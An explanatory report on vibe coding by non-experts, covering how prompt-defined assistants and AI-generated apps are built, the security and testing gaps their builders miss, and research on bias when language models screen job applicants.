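# Vibe coding by non-experts: safety and accountability when AI tools are built from plain-language descriptions

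## What building an AI tool in plain language involves

In vibe coding, a person tells an AI system what a program should do, tries the result and asks for changes, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, reprints the post. Karpathy described accepting every change the AI proposed, pasting error messages back without comment, and working around persistent bugs. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy was an expert describing weekend projects, but people who cannot read code now use the same method to build tools for customers and colleagues.

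The term soon broadened. Many professional programmers now have an AI write all their code but still review it, and a lot of people call that vibe coding too. *Vibe Coding* proposes a separate name for the professionals' practice, "agentic programming", on the grounds that the two differ in both use and consequences. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng also contrast vibe coding with AI-assisted programming, where developers remain responsible for design and review. This distinction is hard to apply from outside because public code archives show who wrote each line but seldom show who read it. They therefore counted an application as vibe-coded if an AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. An application could meet that test even if an engineer had checked every line. From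 here on, this report uses "vibe coding" in the strict sense, where the builder (the person who describes the tool and decides to publish it) judges the tool by how it runs and does not read the code.

People without programming training were making software long before language models, most of them in spreadsheets. Researchers call this end-user programming. People who build spreadsheets write the formulas and can click on a cell to check one, but a vibe coder has usually never seen the instructions the program follows.

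An invented example shows what the builder does and what she doesn't see. A maths tutor wants a tool that gives her pupils feedback on their homework between lessons. When a pupil hands in a solution, the tool should point to the first mistake and offer a hint without revealing the answer. The tutor can build this in two ways.

### Writing instructions for an existing model

The quicker way is a prompt-defined assistant, which combines a general language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which responds to text with text) with a page of written instructions. The best-known example is the custom GPT, a feature of ChatGPT. According to a guide on OpenAI's Academy site, the builder provides instructions on the assistant's functions, tone and behaviours to avoid, example prompts for the opening screen, and documents for it to draw on. The builder can also switch on features such as web search,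 or set up "actions" that fetch or change data in outside services. The tutor writes a paragraph about hints and first mistakes, uploads her marking scheme, tries a few problems in the preview and shares the link.

A pupil who opens the link can read a description and example prompts before typing into a chat box. According to OpenAI's help pages, the reply depends on the instructions, documents and features that the builder has switched on. The platform sends the model text that includes the tutor's instructions and the pupil's message, and the model continues it. "Never give the answer" is part of that text, so it makes an answer less likely but does not block one the way a locked form field blocks typing.

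The tutor sees only her own instructions and the replies she tests. She has no say in how the model is trained, and she won't know how long the platform keeps her pupils' messages unless she looks it up. The platform can also change which model her assistant uses. By 13 February 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. An assistant tested on one of those models now has to run on a different one.

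OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. It recommends plugins instead, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Personal accounts can no longer create new GPTs. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for the Enterprise accounts of large organisations. Google will start retiring its equivalent, Gems, in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*. The tutor's task stays similar, because a plugin's builder also writes instructions in ordinary language, attaches files or services, and leaves the rest to a model.

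### Having an AI write an application

In the second way, the tutor opens a platform such as Lovable or Replit, which turns a description into a working application and can also host it. She asks for a website where pupils can log in, upload a photo of their homework and get a hint, and where she can look through everyone's work. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps by itself, builds the site, and a preview appears. She clicks through it, asks for larger buttons, and clicks through it again. The result is a generated app, most of which is invisible to her.

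The tutor sees only the page. A visitor's browser downloads the page's code and runs it to draw the buttons and the upload form, so any visitor with a little know-how can read that code. Other code runs on a server, a computer that visitors cannot look into. It receives the homework, passes it to a language model and sends back the hint. A database stores the pupils' names, their work and the feedback. A login system identifies each visitor, and a hosting service keeps everything running at a public web address. Setting all this up used to be a large part of a developer's job. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Lovable has offered hosting, a database, file storage and login as a built-in service since September 2025. The tutor can therefore publish her site without knowing that it has a database.

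A database still requires choices, such as whether the site keeps the photos after the pupil has had the hint and whether it asks for a date of birth. If the tutor's description leaves these open, the coding agent decides. She may notice if the site asks for a date of birth, but she probably won't notice whether it keeps the photos.

The choice with the most serious consequences is how to set up access control, the rules for who may read or change which data. A login identifies a visitor but doesn't determine what that visitor may see. Suppose the tutor asks that pupils see only their own homework. The agent could write page code that fetches everyone's work and displays only the logged-in pupil's. Or it could put the rule in the database, commonly through row-level security (rules that apply record by record), so that the database returns only that pupil's records. The two versions look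 identical on screen, but in the first, a visitor who skips the page and sends a request straight to the database can get the whole class's work.

API keys raise a similar problem. An API lets one program use another, and an API key is a secret string that lets a program do so on the key owner's account. The tutor's site may need a key to use the language model that writes the hints, and the company that runs the model charges the key's owner for each use. Visitors can't see a key kept in the server code. If the agent puts it in the page code instead, the hints arrive just as quickly, but any visitor can copy the key and run up the tutor's bill.

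A builder who judges software by running it will catch a dead button within minutes but not a missing access rule, because nothing looks wrong until someone bypasses the page, and a tutor testing her own site has no reason to do that. *Vibe Coding* warns that a request to improve a working app can introduce errors in parts of the code that should not have changed, since a language model does not give the same output every time. After asking for a new colour scheme, the tutor cannot be sure that the login still works as it did. Deng and colleagues attribute the security weaknesses of such apps both to faulty lines of code and to decisions the agent makes, with little human review, about how the parts fit together and which of them to trust.

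The tutor has some help. Lovable said in the announcement of its August 2026 funding round that it had recently added automatic and scheduled security scanning. She can also export the code for a developer to inspect outside the platform, but she has to know that there is something to inspect.

She may not know which model wrote her code, either. Replit made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the default for its paying subscribers in August 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*. When Replit's agent classifies a task as needing a different or more sophisticated model, it switches automatically and later switches back. Lovable also uses different models for different parts of the work. Once the site is running, another model may write the hints.

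### Who builds, and how much

Figures for Lovable are the easiest to find. In November 2025 its chief executive, Anton Osika, said the platform was "closing in on 8 million users", who were building 100,000 new products a day, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*. Deng and colleagues cite more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day for early 2026. Later announcements count total projects, which were above 50 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees*, and above 60 million in August, according to Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026). Sacra puts the total above 70 million by September. The most recent figures, from 19 November 2026, are in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Elena Verna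 (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company. She gives 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion visits a month to apps built on Lovable. An undated customer story, Anthropic's *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, gives over 200,000 new projects a day, which is more than Lovable's own weekly counts support.

All of these numbers come from companies with something to sell, and a project may be an experiment that its maker dropped after ten minutes. Far fewer projects reach the public. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications whose builders had used Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 8,695 that were web applications, 984, or about 11%, were running at a public address. The researchers had already filtered out very small and undocumented projects, so the share of all projects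 that go public could well be lower. Still, if people start a million projects a week and a tenth of them go public, that would be 100,000 new public apps each week.

Other companies' totals are harder to use. Replit hosts "hundreds of millions of projects", according to Abdulhussein and two colleagues (2026) in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, but the company dates from 2016, and the total does not separate AI-written code from code people typed. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). They are the potential audience for a shared prompt-defined assistant, but the figure does not show how many people build one.

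Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of builders on the platform describe their roles as non-technical, and that nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, in fields such as education, retail, finance and healthcare. It draws on usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a survey in May 2026. The Next Web points out that nobody has audited the data and that a survey of active users favours enthusiasts. Some people in non-technical roles, such as founders or designers, may also have learned to program years ago. Even allowing generously for these limitations, a large share of the people publishing software on Lovable probably could not check it.

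Building a tool this way is quick enough that the tutor can find out in an evening whether her pupils want hints, and throw the tool away if they don't. People can also make tools for needs too small to interest a software company, and they no longer have to wait for a developer. McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, a post on Replit's blog, describes a support lead who knows which setting confuses customers every week, but engineering never gets to the fix. Lovable's funding announcement quotes the founder of a travel app who had the idea for 14 years but lacked the millions in funding and the engineering team to build it, and then built it alone. Both companies chose examples that flatter their products, but the frustration they describe is familiar to many office workers.

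It is less clear how far to take this method. *Vibe Coding* recommends it for disposable software used only by its author, or by a close group who understand and accept the risks. The tutor's evening experiment fits that description as long as she is the only one using it. Many of Lovable's customers have long gone beyond it, building customer databases, personnel systems and online shops. In Lovable's survey, eight in ten intended to make money from what they had built. The people whose records are in a personnel system have not accepted any risk, and most will never learn how it was made.

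### Five parties

The tutor's tool involves five parties, and the same five recur in every case. The model provider is the company whose language model does the writing, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The platform turns the description into a working tool and often hosts it. The builder describes the tool and publishes it. The user operates it. An affected person is anyone whose data or interests the tool touches, whether or not they use it. A pupil who uploads homework is both a user and an affected person. A brother mentioned in a word problem about the family's debts is also an affected person, even though he has never seen the site.

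One company can also fill more than one role. OpenAI is both the platform and the model provider for a custom GPT, whereas a Lovable app involves at least two companies. The law has its own categories for these parties, with duties attached, but the plain names are enough to follow what happened in each case.

Accountability here means who must prevent a harm, who must explain it and who must repair it. Suppose a stranger downloads the homework database, including a note about one pupil's dyslexia. The tutor could have prevented this by collecting less, the platform by keeping the database closed by default, and the model provider by training a model that writes stricter access rules. Explaining the leak requires knowing the app's actual access rules, which the tutor never saw. Repairing the harm involves both the platform, which can take the site offline in minutes, and the tutor, who knows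 which families to call.

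## Non-experts writing chatbot prompts: what experiments found

A prompt-defined assistant depends on its written instructions, and a builder like the maths tutor judges those instructions by chatting with the assistant. Researchers were studying how well this works more than a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

### The early experiments

In August 2021, eight Google employees, most of them designers, took part in a three-week sprint to turn product ideas into prototypes with a tool called PromptMaker. They typed instructions or examples into one panel and test inputs into another, then read a language model's output. Jiang, Olson and colleagues interviewed them during the sprint for *PromptMaker* (2022), which also drew on an earlier workshop with three engineers who had been building prototypes this way for months.

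Participants valued the speed. One had sketched an idea in 20 minutes instead of writing a long document to explain it to an engineer. But small changes in wording had effects they could not predict. One participant wanted example sentences for vocabulary words. A prompt beginning "The sentence that uses the word" worked well, while "Use the word in a sentence" did not. The model continued text in whatever way its training data made likely, and the first wording looks more like text that leads into an example. Participants had at first treated the model as a colleague who would understand a request.

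Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had helped. Output varied from run to run, so a better reply could come from the new wording or from chance. One participant wondered whether somebody had upgraded the system. The more experienced prompt writers found it tiring to read and compare so much text, and one said, "I just kind of eyeball it". Jiang and colleagues warned that success on a few inputs may not carry over to real use. They thought prototyping made people more aware of risks and unusual cases, though that is not the same as considering who might be harmed.

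In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people with little or no experience of writing prompts try to improve a chatbot that talks an amateur cook through a recipe, much as a professional chef might. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The researchers built a tool for the study, BotDesigner, that let participants edit the chatbot's instructions, talk to it and mark replies that went wrong. Participants could also rerun new instructions on earlier conversations to check whether the marked replies had improved.

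Left to themselves, the participants explored prompts "opportunistically, not systematically". They chatted with the bot until it made a mistake, edited the instructions and tried again. They tended to treat a problem as solved after one correct reply. When an edit failed, they often concluded that the model could not do what they wanted, though another wording might have worked.

These conclusions would be sensible about a person, since someone who follows an instruction once has probably understood it and will follow it again. One good reply from a language model is much weaker evidence that it will keep following the instruction. Participants carried over other habits from conversation too, phrasing instructions politely and preferring to explain what they wanted rather than give the bot sample dialogue, even though sample dialogue was an effective way to steer GPT-3.

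The study was small, with ten participants and one recipe chatbot, and it had no comparison group of experts. It also used GPT-3, which has long been obsolete. But a builder can draw overly broad conclusions from one or two tries with any model.

### Why a few good conversations prove little

If an instruction works in half of all conversations, a builder who tries it once has an even chance of seeing it succeed and moving on. If an instruction works nine times in ten, one builder in ten will see it fail on the first try and may discard it.

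The maths tutor is more careful and holds ten trial conversations. Suppose her assistant gives away the answer in 5% of conversations. The chance that all ten trials go well is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%, so she will probably see no failure and share the link. If her pupils hold 200 conversations a month with the assistant, it will give away the answer in about ten of them.

| Share of conversations that fail | Chance that ten trials show no failure | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure |
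|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten trials without a failure don't rule out a high failure rate. A tool that fails in a quarter of conversations would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

The calculation also makes the tutor's testing look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that her trials resemble her pupils' conversations. She types tidy problems in full sentences. If the assistant mostly gives in when a pupil pleads that the homework is due in five minutes, she could run a hundred such trials without finding out. She would learn more from a dozen messages from real pupils.

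Every edit to a prompt also weakens the evidence that it works, since a sentence added to fix one reply can spoil another. Rerunning a saved set of awkward conversations after each change would catch some of these problems, and BotDesigner offered a version of this in 2023. Someone still has to read the replies and recognise the bad ones. A maths tutor can spot a wrong hint, but a travel agent may not know when an assistant's answer about visas is wrong.

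### What better models changed

These difficulties were due in good part to weak models. A current chatbot has no trouble with "Use the word 'eccentric' in a sentence", and builders no longer need to work out which phrase resembles the right sort of web page. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), which compares ways to structure prompts, notes that stronger models may gain less from complex prompting. It adds that human judgement is still needed when tools improve prompts automatically, especially where requirements are subtle or depend on specialist knowledge.

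*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment with image generators that separated the effect of a better model from the effect of changes in how people prompt it. In December 2023, researchers asked 2,059 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could, using either an older or a newer model. People with the newer model came closer. About half of the gain came from the model itself, and the rest came from how people changed their prompts to suit it. These participants could see how far off they were because they had the target in front of them, which is usually not possible for people building a chatbot.

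The content of a prompt now seems to matter more than its phrasing. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations for why beginning students fail when they describe a program to a language model. The students may lack technical vocabulary, or they may leave out information the model needs. The evidence favoured missing information. Replacing the students' loose terms with correct ones made little difference unless the original word changed the meaning, as when a student wrote "print" for "return". Students who were stuck often reworded their prompts without adding information, which rarely helped.

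Better models cannot fully solve that problem. If the tutor never says what should happen when a pupil's whole method is wrong, a stronger model will probably handle that case more sensibly, but it may still not do what she wants.

The most direct test of which skills still matter is *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), an ETH Zurich study of 100 university students. All had taken an introductory computer science course and used language models for programming, so they were not complete beginners. Each student answered 12 questions on programming concepts, wrote a short essay explaining a technical idea to a lay reader, and took a test of general reasoning. They also built three small web applications by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model released in May 2025.

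The students explored working sample applications and had to describe what they saw. They did not get a written specification, because they could have pasted it into the chat. One task was to copy an application and another was to add features to one. The third used an application whose labels were chosen to give no hint of its purpose, so the model could not rely on what a meal planner usually looks like. A member of the research team then scored the features of each result without knowing who had made it.

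The platform hid all the code and blurred the model's output as it streamed. Commercial platforms generally let users see the code, but the researchers wanted to measure how well people could specify and correct a program from its behaviour alone. If the code had been visible, some students might have directed edits to particular lines, which would have been closer to ordinary programming, and the stronger computer science students could have benefited from reading it.

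Students with higher computer science scores tended to do better at vibe coding. The correlation between the two scores was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For writing scores it was 0.29. On its own, computer science skill accounts for about 15% of the variation in results and writing skill for about 8% (the squares of the correlations). Together they account for 21%, so most of the difference between students came from something else. The average result was only about 45% of the available points, partly because several students ran out of time when they were close to a solution.

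General reasoning explains some of the pattern. With reasoning scores held constant, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science and to 0.19 for writing, and the writing correlation was no longer statistically significant. Prompts probably account for part of the link between writing and results. An expert who graded the students' prompts without seeing their results gave higher marks to the better essay writers, and students with better prompts tended to build better applications (a correlation of 0.48).

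Two results were unexpected. Writing skill mattered no more for the application without a recognisable purpose than for the one where students added features, and students who used language models more often did somewhat worse (a correlation of -0.26). Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken writing, or that weaker writers may use the models more. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether taking a computer science course would make someone better at vibe coding, although the researchers think practice in breaking problems into parts might help.

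The objection is about half right. Stronger models have removed much of the guesswork over phrasing, but as of Claude Sonnet 4, people who knew more about computing still got better results, even without seeing any code. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but it could be wider for people with no training, since everyone in this group had some.

### Getting a tool to work, and knowing when it fails

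Unlike most builders, the Zurich students had a finished sample application to compare their work with and a counter that showed how many of its features they had tried. In 297 of 300 submissions, they had tried every feature of the sample. The tutor has no finished version of her assistant to compare with and no counter of untried cases. The Zurich scores also cover only visible behaviour, not security, which may depend on a prompt's wording too.

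A better model can even make the remaining failures harder for her to find. If an upgrade cuts the failure rate from 5% to 1%, her pupils will get a fifth as many bad replies, but she will see none in ten trials about 90% of the time, up from 60%.

The same difficulty arises with generated apps. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. Each built four applications, then added features, reorganised the code and changed a feature. The researchers had written down beforehand what each application should do, and they found 23 distinct failures in software that ran and looked normal. In all three image galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened the wrong picture, which a builder would probably notice quickly. She would be less likely to notice that all three conference schedulers lost a rule against booking a speaker into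 two slots. The rule disappeared after a later prompt allowed several speakers per slot.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. They used a broader definition of vibe coding than the strict one, so some respondents do read the code. All three groups gave similar answers about the code's quality and tended to agree that it sometimes looks right but behaves wrongly. But non-developers were more likely than professionals to send another prompt instead of looking for the cause of an error, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers.

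The groups, including the professionals, did not differ significantly in how far they trusted code they didn't fully understand, or in running it once to see if it worked. Practice seems to matter more than job title. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, membership in the three groups no longer predicted how people checked their work. Those who wrote more code on their own checked more often. All of these findings are self-reported, and people may overstate their diligence.

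Someone who can't check the code may ask an AI to do it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by the same team, collected 518 first-hand accounts from blogs, forums and similar sources, and found that this habit was widespread, as was skipping testing. AI checks do help. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four working applications and asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find them. Claude found the most, 26, when the prompt listed the features the user had requested and the kinds of edge case to look for. Most other combinations of model and prompt found far fewer, though the researchers ran each combination only once. The models were good at finding a wrong value in one place, but more often missed faults that appeared only under certain conditions or when two parts of the program interacted. In one case a model identified the relevant code but described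 it as intentional.

FlowCheck, the researchers' own tool, caught all 30 planted faults without a false alarm. A builder clicks on parts of the running page to state a rule, for instance that pressing "Apply" must change the total. The software then checks the code against that rule in the same way every time. But the researchers had written the rules for these four applications themselves, and the planted faults broke those rules. A builder would have to think of each rule first, or recognise a good one if an AI proposed it.

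## A prompt that ranks job applicants: how unfairness enters and goes unseen

The maths tutor can recognise a wrong hint when she reads one, but a manager who asks a language model to shortlist CVs may never get a reply that is recognisably wrong. Suppose the manager of a garden centre has 200 applications for a customer service job. He uploads them to an assistant he has set up, with this instruction: "Choose the ten strongest candidates. We want a good fit for a friendly, fast-moving team. I've attached the CVs of three people who did well in this job." The model returns ten names, each with a sensible reason.

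He can check whether those ten people look qualified, but neither he nor an equally qualified applicant who came eleventh can tell whether she ranked lower because of her name. To find out, someone would have to compare how the tool treats similar people, and ordinary use of the tool doesn't require that.

### Where unfairness can enter

Some of the unfairness is in the model before the manager types anything. Language models learn from text written by people, including those people's assumptions about who does which job. Stanford University (2025) described an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote CVs for imaginary applicants and then rated them. It gave older men the highest ratings, even when their CVs started from the same information as the women's. Because ChatGPT also wrote the CVs, the experiment isolates the effect of age less cleanly than changing the birth date on a finished CV would.

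The manager's own wording can make the ranking less fair. A phrase like "good fit" leaves the model to work out what fits. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the closest test of this. It started with short screening prompts under which models treated matched candidates almost equally, then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for matched groups then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men, in models that included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different combinations of details changed the gaps unpredictably, so a manager could not have guessed the effect by rereading the prompt.

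The model may also treat traits shared by the three sample CVs as requirements, for example if all three employees were young men who had played team sports. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) reports a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago in which language models made simulated hiring decisions about members of invented ethnic groups. The models sorted the groups into different occupations, and did so more than human participants. They could not have learned stereotypes about invented groups from their training data, so they must have formed them during the task. This evidence is indirect, because learning from a run of hiring decisions is different from reading three sample CVs.

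Deleting names would still leave proxies, details that tend to go with a group without naming it. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. That line was enough to bias the model's decisions. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the gap between the two groups shrank when the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of race, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

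A home address or a career gap could work the same way, since neighbourhoods differ in ethnic make-up and mothers take more career breaks than fathers. Neither has been studied as much in these experiments. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) lists place of residence as a subject for future work.

### What matched CVs reveal

To test whether an applicant's name affects the result, researchers give a model two CVs that are identical except for the name. Economists have long tested human employers this way. *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (University of Washington, 2024) reported significant racial and gender bias in how three language models ranked CVs. Later results have been mixed.

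Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, closely followed the design of experiments on human employers. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Thirteen of the models also judged a second set of pairs, which compared men and women.

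GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, two of them on weak evidence, and the other four showed no clear gap. The largest gap, 3.0 points, was in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

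| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 points for Black names (weak evidence) | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Gao and colleagues think developers may have overcorrected some models when training bias out of them, but did not test that explanation. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026.

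Bias can also depend on whether a model is asked to compare applicants or score them separately. Rozado showed 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Over about 30,700 decisions in 70 occupations, the models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible. The garden centre manager uploads all his CVs at once, so he is asking the model to compare them.

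Rozado also found that the order of the CVs mattered more than the applicants' sex, with the models choosing the first CV 63.5% of the time. If something similar happens with longer lists, the order in which the manager uploads his files could decide who gets an interview.

An average gap close to zero can also hide gaps within occupations. In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University published an experiment with six models and 98 occupations in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. In a comment for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco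 Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, said that in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Score differences were small, about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations, but they matter for people near the cut-off.

Two more experiments show that the favoured group can vary. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test with about 361,000 fictitious CVs in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. A tool could therefore look fair to Black applicants on average while marking down Black men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Part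 of the gap came from stereotyped wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they kept this wording the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

The manager therefore can't learn much about his own tool from a headline about AI favouring women or men. The direction of the bias can change with the model, the job and the prompt, and a platform may switch models after he has tested the tool.

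These experiments are also limited because researchers, not managers, wrote the prompts. Managers might write vaguer ones, or add personal preferences that no researcher thought to test. The tool closest to the manager's is a custom GPT that researchers built for a 2024 experiment on disability, which Keita and colleagues describe. GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it listed disability-related awards, and fairness instructions reduced the bias.

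The applicants were fictitious, so nobody was held accountable for the results. But in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, Gao and colleagues report. Those claims are still allegations.

### When the unfairness is in the code

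The manager could instead ask a coding agent to build a program that scores applicants by a formula. The agent then chooses the formula, and the program uses it for every applicant.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested how often such rules are unfair. They had nine openly available models complete partly written programs for hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. The hiring programs received each applicant's sex, race and age as well as relevant skills. The prompts included an example of a fair program but did not ask for fairness. The researchers counted a program as biased if it gave different scores to people who differed only in a sensitive attribute.

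When the models wrote code straight away, 42% of the hiring programs were biased, compared with 25% when they reasoned in text first. For medical treatment programs, the share fell from 81% to 54%. Reasoning first did not always prevent bias. One model's notes included a reminder not to disadvantage any group, but its code then gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

A non-expert's app might do better or worse than these figures. The models tested were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and commercial platforms use stronger ones. The tasks also supplied the sensitive details, whereas the manager's application form might not ask for race. But the researchers checked only for direct use of those details, so a program that deducted points for a career gap would have passed. The tasks came from an existing test set introduced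 in *FairCoder* (2025), which found that models tend to avoid familiar biases, such as those about sex, but still discriminate severely elsewhere.

An unfair rule in code is easier to catch than an unfair tendency in a prompt-defined assistant. If the program adds a point for men, the manager can enter the same applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and see the scores differ. A developer could also find the rule by reading the code. But the manager won't run the test or ask a developer to check the code unless he suspects a problem.

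### How many applicants it takes to notice

Bias in a prompt-defined assistant may change only a few decisions in a hundred, so comparing a single pair of CVs will rarely expose it. The manager could check the assistant's overall results instead. Suppose that over a year it shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The selection ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of adverse impact, where a practice screens out one group disproportionately. A low ratio does not prove unfairness, because the two groups may differ in experience or in which jobs they applied for.

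Chance alone could also explain the gap. If the tool had treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear about one time in ten. With 20 applicants in each group, shortlisting six men and four women would give the same ratio of 0.67, and replacing one of those men with a woman would raise it to 1.

Statisticians can work out how many applicants a reliable check needs. Suppose the tool's true rates are 30% and 20%. The manager wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is approximately

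(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap between them. He would need about 580 applicants in all. With only 100 in each group, he would detect the gap a little more than a third of the time. A smaller gap takes many more applicants to detect. If the true rates were 30% and 27%, a gap about as large as the biggest racial gap Gao and colleagues found, he would need roughly 3,500 people in each group.

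Combining results from different jobs might give him those numbers, but it can mislead. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues show this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of four million real applications to 156 employers, all scored by one vendor's algorithms rather than by a manager's prompt. Earlier work had pooled the vendor's data and found little adverse impact. Looking at each position separately, they found that about 26% of Black applicants' applications had gone to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. In the Bocconi experiment, too, gaps in different occupations cancelled out. Carrasco Farré therefore argues for auditing each occupation separately, which leaves a small employer with even fewer applicants to count.

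### Which remedies help

A matched-pair test avoids part of this difficulty, because the two candidates have the same qualifications and the manager can make up as many pairs as he likes, but he still needs a lot of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two candidates different answers in only 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%, and in almost a third of those it accepted the candidate with the Black name. If the manager had swapped the names on 20 CVs, he would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no change. For an 80% chance of detecting that model's bias, he would have needed nearly 1,000 pairs. That is too many to paste into a chat window by hand, but a coding agent could write a program to run them. The result would apply only to the prompt, model and attribute he had tested.

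The test could also be faulty. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, notes that researchers rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. A simple check would be to tell the model to favour men and see whether the test detects the bias.

Adding an instruction to be fair is much easier but unreliable. Such instructions worked well in early experiments with simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks then tried four versions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When they added company details or a strict selection target, the large gaps still appeared on average across the four versions. In the Bocconi experiment, according to Carrasco Farré, asking for neutrality did almost nothing, while asking the models to favour women changed scores by more than 20%, far more than the original bias. An instruction can therefore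 change the scores, but the manager cannot tell whether it has corrected them by the right amount.

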